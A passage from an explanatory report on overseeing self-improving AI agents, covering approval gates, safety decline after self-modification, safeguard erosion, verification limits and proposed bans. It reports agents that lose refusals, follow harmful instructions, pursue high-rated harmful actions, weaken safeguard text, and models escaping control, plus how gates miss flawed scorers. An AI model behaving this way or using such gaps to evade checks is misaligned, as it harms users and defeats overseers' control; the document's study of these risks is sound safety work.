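Hyperagents, from Meta and several universities, extends the design by letting the agent rewrite the part that produces later improvements. Changes to this part seem to help on other kinds of tasks too. Zhang and colleagues evolved agents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to grading mathematical proofs. Within 50 rounds, the transferred agents produced graders with a median score of 0.63, while those produced by the original agent scored 0. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, so the experiments don't show endlessly accelerating self-improvement.

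*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a more explicit boundary. The editable part, the "genome", contains prompts, tools, skills, memory and the procedure for proposing changes. Everything that could affect the agent's grades is in a "kernel" that the agent can't write to.

| System | What the agent could change | What it could not change | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
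| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | The model, the tests, the choice of parents and the prompt that requests improvements | Designed the fixed parts |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the part that proposes changes | The model, the scoring, the task data, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | Designed the fixed parts and oversaw the experiments |
| Infinity Machine | The genome | The kernel, including scoring, hidden test data, budget and the gate | Ran the system, and had to review unusually large gains |

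#### The gate in the Infinity Machine

To change the genome, one agent reads the records of recent runs and proposes a single edit, with its reasons and predicted effects. The kernel rejects the edit if it touches more than 12 files or any file outside the genome. It then tests the old and new versions on two sets of tasks, one hidden from the agent. It accepts the change only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the old version's. If the gain exceeds 0.3, the kernel holds the change for a person to review, since a jump that large may come from a flaw in the scoring.

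Only one change the system derived itself was graded this way. It added four pieces of advice, such as not repeating searches that earlier notes already covered. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the visible tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the hidden tasks, but the cost doubled, so the gate rejected the change. Every discovery Ganesan reports therefore came from the original genome. The rule for calling in a person could not have applied, because scores stop at 1, so the largest possible gain was 0.073.

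People had far more influence outside the gate. In the main research work, Ganesan chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs, updated the agent's notes between sessions and sometimes replaced its search strategies by hand.

In the system's autonomous mode, a person only writes a goal and starts the run. An agent writes the scoring program, which would otherwise need human approval. The kernel tests the program on cases with known answers, and a second agent tries to cheat it. A third agent checks the final result without seeing the scoring program.

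In one of three autonomous runs, all these checks missed a scoring program that gave worse results higher scores. The task was to find a network that sorts 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The program gave a network with 186 comparisons a score of 1.0 and the record 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would have left it out of its report. The checks showed that the program identified valid networks, but not that it gave smaller ones higher scores. Human approval might not have helped either, because Ganesan had made the same mistake in a handwritten task, though that run was cancelled before any agent started work.

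### An external gate for self-written rules

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, provide much more evidence on what a gate rejects. They ran 16 pairs of experiments with four models, on tasks such as using apps, running commands and serving customers. In each pair, one agent worked normally, while the other could write rules for itself after a failure but could not edit the gate, the scoring or the stored test cases.

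The gate tested a new rule by replaying up to three earlier failures and up to two "protected" cases, in which something had gone well. To pass, the rule had to raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 on one of the failures, without lowering any measured score by 0.05 or more on any replayed case.

The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate kept 1,244 and rejected 1,062. Replay decided 803 of these cases:

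| Result of the replay | Rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the failure without harming a protected case | 420 | Keep |
| Fixed the failure but harmed a protected case | 211 | Reject |
| Did not fix the failure | 172 | Reject |

Replay therefore accounts for 383 rejections. Of the 631 rules that fixed the failure that prompted them, a third made something else worse. For the shop's assistant, such a rule might be "Always ask for the order number before paying a refund." It would prevent a payment to the wrong person, but a customer who had lost the number would get no help. A reviewer who saw only the failure and the proposed rule would probably approve it. She would be more likely to notice the problem if the approval screen showed replayed cases that the rule made worse.

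Where the gate couldn't replay a case, it checked whether the failure became less common over the next three sessions. This test had no protected cases and was easy to pass. If the system had no earlier record of the failure, the gate set the earlier failure rate at 100%, so one clean session out of three was enough. The gate rejected nothing on the command-line tasks, which allowed no replay.

The agents that could write rules had higher average task scores in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test agents whose rules took effect without a gate, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the gate. The gate raised total costs by 72% and made runs roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

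Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. In one run, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last, while the agent's advantage over its unmodified copy fell from +0.017 to −0.016. The rules may have contradicted one another, or their number may have distracted the model. A reviewer who approved each rule separately would have missed this too, so someone also has to test the whole set periodically.

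This gate was a program, and no person approved individual rules. Its scores measured whether the agent completed its tasks, so a rule that made the agent faster and less careful with private data could have passed.

### Safety can decline as performance improves

Several experiments have found that AI agents can become less safe after changing themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflows. One of them, SEAgent, operates a computer and retrains its own weights on tasks based on its recent failures. After this self-training, it was less safe in most categories of risk on a set of risky computer tasks. It followed harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

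A system can become less safe without any change to its weights. A coding agent called SE-Agent spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and saved notes on the strategies it had learned. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A reviewer reading the notes would have seen programming advice, so only a separate safety test was likely to reveal the problem.

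In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave models a memory of past actions and customer feedback. A service agent might, for instance, offer refunds to people who hadn't asked because earlier refunds had earned good ratings. The leading models often chose actions that had scored well but harmed the user or the business, and some did so in more than 60% of cases. The 40 test cases were designed to elicit this behavior, so the figure doesn't measure how often it happens in normal use.

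Later studies also found that self-improvement can make agents less safe. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents before and after self-improvement, using tests designed to provoke failures. The improved agents completed more tasks in all but one combination of model and changed component, but they also had more safety failures overall. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that safety declined even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. Giving the agents examples of refusals improved safety, but they then refused too many legitimate requests.

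A gate should therefore test safety separately from usefulness. Rejecting a bad change may not be enough. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) found that keeping the old version after a rejection can preserve a failure that the tests have already detected. Suppose a test shows that the shop's assistant reveals customers' addresses, but the assistant's proposed repair breaks refunds. If the gate only rejects the repair, the leak continues. The operator should switch off the address tool until a better repair is ready.

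#### Losing one safeguard at a time

Even a gate that tests for harm can miss the gradual loss of safeguards. In a study by So and colleagues, an agent's notes sometimes contained another person's password. Four written safeguards told the agent, in different ways, not to use that password. With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of these safeguards were each enough to keep misuse at or below 5%. Deleting one of the two caused almost no visible harm because the other still worked.

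The margin of a set of safeguards is the smallest number of deletions that would push harm above the 5% limit. The full set had a margin of 2. In one run, a gate that checked for new harm accepted three deletions in a row, and the margin fell to 1. After those deletions, the agent still misused passwords in only 2.5% of tests with the original model, but in 57.5% when a weaker model used the same instructions.

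More testing can make an AI system more likely to lose a safeguard that reduces its performance. In one set of runs, a safeguard lowered the agent's task success rate by about 15 percentage points. A gate that tested each change on 20 tasks preserved the safeguard in all six harnesses, but one that used 40 tasks allowed its removal in all six, because the larger test was better at detecting that removing it improved performance.

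Most of the 411 loops in the study were designed to propose deletions, so they show what a gate will let through, not how often agents try to delete safeguards. In the 18 loops where a model rewrote the text freely, it seldom deleted a whole safeguard but often weakened the checks inside one. Making the safety text uneditable preserved the safety margin, as did testing every proposed version with each remaining safeguard removed in turn.

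### A mathematical limit on approval by testing

Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 unsafe proposals is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 300 unsafe proposals, the chance is 95%. With any fixed error rate above zero, it approaches certainty as the proposals continue.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate could avoid this by becoming stricter over time. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and uₙ the chance that it accepts a safe, useful one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

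- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … must be finite, which keeps the total risk bounded;
- u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + … must be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

A gate could meet the first condition with δₙ = 0.01/n². These error rates add up to about 0.016, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change is at most 1.6%. But the gate must become extremely strict. Suppose it gives each change a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate then accepts:

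| Proposal | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 9.2% |
| 10th | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 100th | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

Even if every proposal were safe, this gate would on average accept less than one change over an endless run.

Scrivens proves a general version of this result. For any gate that classifies changes by measured features,

uₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. If δₙ is at most c/nᵖ with p > 1, then uₙ is at most a constant times 1/nᵖᵝ. That series has a finite sum when pβ > 1, and the theorem's assumptions guarantee a suitable β. Useful acceptances therefore have a finite total too, and the second condition fails.

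#### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on several assumptions. Safe and unsafe changes must overlap, so that no measurement the gate makes can rule out an unsafe change while admitting some safe ones. The two groups can't differ too much, as measured by Rényi divergence, and their distributions must stay the same over time. The permitted error must fall at least as fast as c/nᵖ. The changes must come from a continuous range, such as small adjustments to weights.

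The last assumption limits the theorem's relevance to current systems. Hyperagents, the Infinity Machine and the rule-writing agents all edit text or code, not weights, so the proof doesn't directly cover them. The 63% calculation still applies to them if the gate's errors are independent. Where the theorem applies, it would still apply if a human reviewer replaced the program but also had to judge each change from overlapping evidence.

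If the permitted error falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), its total is still finite but the theorem no longer applies. The best classifier might then meet both conditions, but Scrivens shows that progress would still be slow. With the same two bell curves, one million proposals and a total error budget of 1, a classifier can accept at most about 87 useful changes. A method that proved safety and accepted half of the useful changes would accept 500,000.

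#### Proving safety instead

The one solution that Scrivens proves is to accept a change only if a mathematical proof shows it is safe. Suppose a robot's present controller always keeps it at least 10 cm from any obstacle. If changing the controller's weights by a distance of 1 can shift the robot's path by at most 5 cm, any change smaller than 2 keeps the robot clear of every obstacle. In general, the safe distance is r = m/L, where m is the safety margin and L is the most that the path can shift per unit of change. The gate never accepts an unsafe change because it accepts only changes smaller than r.

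The proof covers only the situations and the property that someone specified. It also counts accepted changes without measuring how much they help. If every accepted version must stay within distance r of the original, the system can keep changing forever without getting much better. It can move further only if someone proves that a new starting point is safe.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting level. All 50 changes inside the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it, so the gate accepted only 35% of the safe changes. The guarantee also depended on the value of L, which was an estimate. Nobody has a comparable definition of "won't misuse a customer's password" that a program could prove a large model meets.

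Scrivens also lists situations that the theorem does not cover. A classifier may be good enough if the run is short, perhaps 100 changes, or if the operator limits changes to a range that someone has already checked, such as the shop assistant's changes of tone.

### Credentials that lapse when the configuration changes

An approval gate works only if every self-modification passes through it. As a second safeguard, an operator can make the agent's access depend on an approved configuration, so that the agent loses access after an unapproved change. Laptops with encrypted disks can use a similar check, in which a security chip releases the disk key only if the start-up software matches an earlier record.

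For the server agent, approval would cover the model version, instructions, skills, tools, permissions and harness code. A program outside the agent's control computes a hash of all of them, as the gateway did for a single tool call. It then issues a credential that works only with that hash. Before each tool call, the gateway computes the hash of the configuration that is actually running:

- if it matches the approved hash, the call goes ahead under the usual rules;
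- if it differs, the credential no longer works, and someone has to approve the new configuration or restore the old one.

If the agent rewrote its restart rule at night, it could still produce text, but it couldn't restart anything. Going back to the old rule would restore its access without another review. The program has to hash the files itself, because an agent that reported its own hash could report the old one.

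Including the model version in the hash matters because the same instructions can be much less safe with another model, as the password experiment showed. But the hash would stay the same if a supplier replaced a rented model under the same name.

Memory is harder to handle because the server agent updates its notes every day. If the hash included those notes, each day's update would cancel the agent's credential, and engineers would soon approve the renewals by reflex. If the hash left them out, a note could act as an unreviewed rule. A reasonable compromise is to hash any text that the harness loads as instructions, and to treat other notes as information that can't authorise an action.

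The operator also has to decide what the agent can still do when its credential lapses. Cutting off all access could leave the shop without help during an outage, so the agent might keep permission to read logs and call an engineer but lose permission to change anything. A valid credential shows only that someone approved the agent's exact configuration. If the tests behind that approval missed a problem, the agent will still have full access despite the problem.

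## Proposals to ban self-improvement without human approval

An operator that ties its agent's access to an approved configuration does so by choice. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed binding rules for the most far-reaching kind of self-modification, which they usually call recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The first prominent proposal required human approval for any improvement, but most of the later ones would limit, delay or measure the process instead.

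### The Beijing statement of 2024

Scientists from China and the West met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 as part of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five "red lines". The first is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

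This wording requires more than approval, because "assistance" means that a person has to take part in the work. The red line would also exclude any system able to improve itself alone, even if it never did. The statement doesn't specify which human must approve, so either an engineer at the developer or a government inspector would satisfy it. Taken literally, it would also stop Microsoft's server agent from updating its own notes, although the scientists were probably thinking of much larger changes.

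For enforcement, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Countries would keep their access to global markets only if their rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The statement has no legal force, and the officials made no reported commitment to adopt it.

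### International calls in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The organisers suggested self-improvement as one possible red line. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that no agreement existed about four months before the deadline.

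The Rome Declaration, produced at a meeting in July 2026, is a narrower proposal. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quotes its call to prevent "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it. This wording would let a company's AI systems build their successors unaided as long as people could watch and stop them. The declaration therefore accepts what Baum and Laux call a human on the loop, whereas the Beijing statement requires a human in the loop.

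#### The leaders' call

On 21 September 2026, a group of national leaders and ministers and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The appeal concerns human control in general and doesn't mention self-improvement. Its central sentence is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

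The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds. Those thresholds could include one for self-improvement, but the leaders don't propose it. Testing before deployment may come too late to control self-improvement, because a company can use a new model to develop the next one before it releases either.

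#### The civil-society statement

Three days later, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), written with the French safety centre CeSIA and The Future Society, welcomed the leaders' call but made a more specific one, urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely".

The signatories object that AI companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to use the companies' existing limits to set a common threshold, which independent experts would verify. An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally. Outside auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings. Governments would also create shutdown mechanisms for emergencies.

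The statement doesn't require a person to approve each improvement, and it leaves the threshold and the meaning of "safely" to later negotiations. It is clearer about who decides than the Beijing statement is, because the developer could no longer make that decision itself.

Earlier that month, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had similarly urged countries to press AI companies to immediately limit self-improvement until researchers find out how to make it safe (cited in Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*).

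### Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act

The closest thing to an approval requirement in the American proposals is a bill planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from California. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes it from a CNBC report of 28 September. The bill would ban two things:

- models that recursively improve themselves;
- models that, without a person's involvement, alter their main goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down.

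The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. A new federal agency would write safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and set standards for testing and human control. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory (a developer of the most advanced models) and report directly to the agency.

The bill would also impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and on people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

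The available summary doesn't explain what a single approval would cover. The agency might license a company, a training run or each change that an AI system proposed. Reviewing every change would require a large staff. If four companies each let their AI systems run 500 research experiments a day, and each experiment took half an hour to review, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a day, or the full working time of 125 people. An agency would almost certainly have to approve ranges of work in advance, and the effectiveness of its approvals would then depend on how well it defined those ranges.

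Khanna had only announced a plan in September, and Stan had not seen the bill. No text or record of its introduction appears to have become public by early December 2026. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed will lapse when it ends in early January 2027, so Khanna would have to introduce or reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

### Related bills

Other American bills address the same fear without requiring approval of self-improvement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence itself rather than a method of developing it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would be permanent, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*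 (Barrett, 2026).

Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The official summary doesn't mention self-improvement, but the pause would presumably stop much of it for a time.

A bipartisan bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan would only measure self-improvement. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, the bill would direct a federal centre to track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own. Federal evaluators could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review. That authority would apply to testing agreements between companies and the government,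 so it might not cover a company without one.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A developer could comply and still let its models build their successors without human approval.

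#### California's speed limits

California has moved further than Congress. In November 2026 the state government published recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input".

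On 7 December, state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes as setting "speed limits". Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists its main parts:

- a cap on the share of computing power that a company may devote to recursive self-improvement;
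- a waiting period before a company may use a new model internally to train others;
- monthly reports on the use of computing power, which independent evaluators would verify.

The bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, which Becker didn't name. The state's emergency services office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

A second report, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), says the office could impose limits after a finding that AI progress was accelerating dangerously. Because the two reports differ, it is unclear whether the limits would apply from the start.

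The same article reports that another senator, Jerry McNerney, proposed a temporary pause on developing the technology. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) calls the pause a moratorium. A separate McNerney measure would require outside evaluators to provide continuous human oversight of AI development. All these bills are at the start of the legislative process.

### The case for a ban

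#### Knowing which system someone approved

If a person approves a model after months of testing and the model then builds a successor, those tests may be little help in predicting how the successor will behave. She can test the successor too, but by then AI systems may have written much of the code that trains it and some of the code that tests it.

This is already a practical concern. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's filing for its public share sale, as reported in Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The Future of Life Institute campaigns against self-improvement, but the figure comes from Anthropic. A flaw in the current Claude could therefore get into the tools that people use to examine the next one. In the Infinity Machine, the scoring program written by an agent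 gave worse results higher scores, which shows on a small scale how this could happen without bad intent.

This argument supports independent tests at least as strongly as it supports a ban. If a separate team wrote the tests without the model's help, humans would have better evidence for deciding whether to approve the successor.

#### Changes that come faster than reviews

The signatories of AI Safety Connect's statement argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. Suppose a thorough safety review takes 60 days. The first new model takes 180 days to build, and each later model takes 20% less time than the one before. The sixth then takes

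180 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 59 days,

which is less than the review. Without a gate, the company could replace each model before anyone had finished reviewing it. With a strict gate, the successor would wait, so development could not literally outrun the review. But the company would spend more time waiting than building, and would have a strong reason to demand shorter reviews.

The steady 20% gain is an assumption. Chip shortages, or experiments that take a fixed amount of time, could stop the acceleration. There is some evidence that the acceleration has begun. The Future of Life Institute cites a report by the evaluation group METR, which found that AI had nearly doubled the speed of development at Anthropic. But the argument depends on each generation speeding up the next, and a single twofold gain doesn't establish that.

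#### Systems that resist correction

People can correct most mistaken approvals by restoring an earlier version of the system, but not if the change has weakened their ability to stop it. The second part of Khanna's ban therefore makes sense even to someone who doubts the first. Developers seldom have a good reason to let a model alter its own shutdown controls, so a rule against it would interfere with very little ordinary research.

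Supporters of controls point to recent escapes. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that experimental models had escaped its control and breached other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Focal News reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks.

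These incidents show that AI systems can get past human controls. As reported, none of them involved a system that first changed itself to avoid correction. They are good evidence that stronger containment is needed, but only indirect evidence of the danger that a ban on self-improvement is meant to prevent.

Some people in the industry share the concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", in a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, goes further and says "most experts" believe that people will lose control if AI systems build their own successors, though he cites no survey.

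### Where self-improvement begins

AI developers already use their models throughout their research. A model may write training code, grade another model's answers or produce examples for it to learn from. A ban on all of this would stop nearly all work on advanced AI. A company could avoid a ban that covered only work with no human involvement by giving an employee a trivial task, such as typing "continue" once a day.

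The proposals draw the line in different places. They would probably apply to four ways of building a new model as follows:

| How the company builds its next model | Beijing statement | Rome Declaration | California's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers use a model to write code, then review it | Allowed | Allowed | Not self-improvement |
| A model designs and trains the successor, and a manager approves it once | Doubtful, because approval alone isn't assistance | Depends on whether one approval keeps it from being "fully automated" | Depends on whether approval counts as "human input" |
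| A model does everything, while staff watch and can stop it | Forbidden | Allowed | Self-improvement, which the state could cap |
| A model does everything, and nobody can stop it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Self-improvement, which the state could cap |

The narrower definitions answer the complaint that a ban would outlaw ordinary research, since they clearly exclude an engineer who reviews a model's code. But they don't settle the case in the second row, where companies are most likely to end up. As models become more capable, people can gradually hand over the choice of experiments, the analysis and the design to them while still giving formal approval at the end.

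Becker's bill avoids part of this difficulty by limiting computing power, which is measurable, but someone still has to decide which computing counts. For example, if a model runs experiments to make its successor refuse harmful requests more often, the company could report the work as safety research, although the experiments might also make the successor more capable.

A percentage cap also lets a company use more chips for self-improvement as it acquires more. Under a 10% cap, a company with one million chips could use 100,000 this way, or 200,000 if it doubled its stock. The state could offset this by lowering the percentage at its quarterly review, but only if it knew how many chips the company had added.

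Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence whatever method a company uses to build it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* takes the same approach. Its signatories want to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely.

A company may not discover that a model has a banned capability until after training it. Supporters of a red line on self-improvement see an advantage in its earlier timing, because it would stop a process that could lead to superintelligence before superintelligence is built. The two kinds of ban could work together, but each would need a workable definition.

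### Other objections and the replies to them

#### Approval in name only

A human approval requirement could become a formality. If Anthropic's paid testers refused only 14% of clearly dangerous commands, there is little reason to expect a hurried manager to spot a subtle flaw in a model's plan for its successor. The plan might contain thousands of decisions, and the model might know more about the subject than the manager. Even a diligent reviewer could then delay the process slightly without changing the result.

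The Beijing statement's requirement of human "assistance" should make informed approval more likely, because someone who has helped build a system should understand it better than someone who only approves it. But the statement doesn't specify how much assistance is required, and an employee who starts a training run has arguably assisted.

A stronger reply is to take the decision away from the developer. Under Khanna's plan, an agency would approve the activity and get its own information from auditors inside each laboratory. AI Safety Connect's proposal would also require the developer to demonstrate safety, so a reviewer could refuse approval because the evidence was poor, without finding a flaw herself. This requirement seems the most useful change any of the proposals makes to the ordinary approval gate. It would still fail if the authority had too few experts, or if political pressure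 made refusal impossible in practice.

#### Checking compliance

An inspector can confirm that a company trained a model, because training takes large amounts of computing power and electricity. It is much harder to find out who decided how to train it. The entry in the company's records might be the same whether an engineer chose an experiment or accepted a model's suggestion without reading it.

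Khanna's auditors could compare those records with what they saw people do. The criminal penalty for disabling logging would also discourage employees from removing the evidence. The Whitesides bill would give evaluators figures on work done without human review, but the companies would produce those figures. Outsiders would verify Becker's monthly reports, though mainly the parts on computing power, which are easier to check.

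Monitoring inside known laboratories would not reveal a secret project elsewhere. Registering large training runs, as the Beijing scientists proposed, could help if the project needed many chips. It would be less useful for detecting improvements to a model's instructions, tools or harness, which may require little computing power.

#### Rivals who carry on

A company or country that stops work on self-improving AI alone may lose its lead to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Supporters of a ban mostly accept this, so they ask governments to act. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

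Khanna's bill would ask the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use export controls to deter China and other adversaries. The Beijing statement would use access to global markets as leverage, which might influence a company that wants to sell its models but not an army that builds one for its own use.

Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, wants governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that would let countries check how others use their AI chips. Brakel says it could enable a future agreement between the United States and China, so it doesn't yet answer the objection. Until countries can check on one another, a country that adopts a ban can only hope that the benefits at home outweigh the advantage it gives rivals. It is easier to argue that they would for a ban on altering shutdown controls, which would burden a company little, than for a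 halt to all automated research.

### What the laboratories do now

The largest developers have written their own thresholds for self-improvement. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeps up that pace for several months.

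At the High level, OpenAI requires stronger security. At the Critical level, it commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the Critical level and whether the safeguards are adequate.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate thresholds for accelerating and automating AI development. The acceleration threshold is a substantial increase in the speed of AI progress over historical rates. The automation threshold is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. The framework recommends security levels for both, mainly to prevent theft of the model. Google DeepMind also said it would review the safety case, its written argument that a model is safe enough, before large-scale internal use of models that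 reach these thresholds. That review resembles an approval requirement, but it covers the use of a model rather than each improvement the model makes.

Anthropic's threshold is progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to the Future of Life Institute, the company warned investors in its filing that it "may imminently meet" this definition. The institute also says Anthropic's 2026 revision of its scaling policy abandoned promises to pause unsafe development and removed important triggers for self-improvement. This is a critic's description, but it points to a weakness of every voluntary threshold, since a company can change the rule as it approaches the limit.

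The thresholds also aren't equivalent. A twofold acceleration, such as the one METR reported at Anthropic, would be far below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical level, yet Anthropic says it may soon reach its own limit. Though the measures differ too much to compare exactly, the same progress could trigger one company's safeguards but not another's, which supports AI Safety Connect's demand for a common threshold.

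#### Google DeepMind's 88% figure

Google DeepMind published data showing that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

If the company made 10,000 changes in a week, about 1,200 would have gone through without that kind of human help. The figure doesn't measure how important those changes were. It also isn't an approval rate, because a person can steer a change without reviewing the result, or approve a change they didn't steer.

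In an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. This appears to conflict with the October finding. Kavukcuoglu may have been using a broader definition that includes AI helping people, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. To enforce a ban, a regulator would need to know which explanation is correct.

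#### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Staff could use the time to look for problems before the model influenced its successor.

The 14-day wait would slow development only a little at present. If a new generation takes 180 days, the wait adds at most 8%, and probably less, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If generations shortened to 30 days, it could add up to 47%. A fixed delay therefore becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, and more tempting to drop. Becker's bill would legally require the companies it covers to observe a similar wait.

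#### Which measures require approval

The earlier test, asking what happens if nobody does anything, separates approval requirements from the rest:

| Measure | If nobody acts | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna's planned ban | Self-improvement remains illegal | Approval by an agency |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Development stays halted once OpenAI decides a model has reached it | Approval by the company itself |
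| Google DeepMind's safety-case review | Large-scale internal use should wait | Approval by the company itself, for use of the model |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Research with the new model begins on day 15 | Delay |
| Becker's cap on computing power | Work below the cap continues | Limit on scale |
| Google DeepMind's 88% figure | Work continues | Measurement |
| Whitesides and Harrigan's bill | Work continues | Measurement |

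Only the first measure, which is still a plan, would take the decision away from the company that wants to go ahead. None of the laboratories' published measures requires a person to approve every improvement that an AI system makes to itself or its successor.

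## How oversight changes as systems become more autonomous

A company with one server agent can have an engineer approve every restart. If it runs 20 agents around the clock, it has to decide which steps people will still approve and what will replace approval for the rest. Since the 1970s, engineers have described these choices with scales that rank systems by how much they do before a person has any input.

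### Levels of autonomy

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. For the restart of prod-api, its ten levels would look like this:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer finds the fault and chooses a remedy without help |
| 2 | The computer lists every possible remedy |
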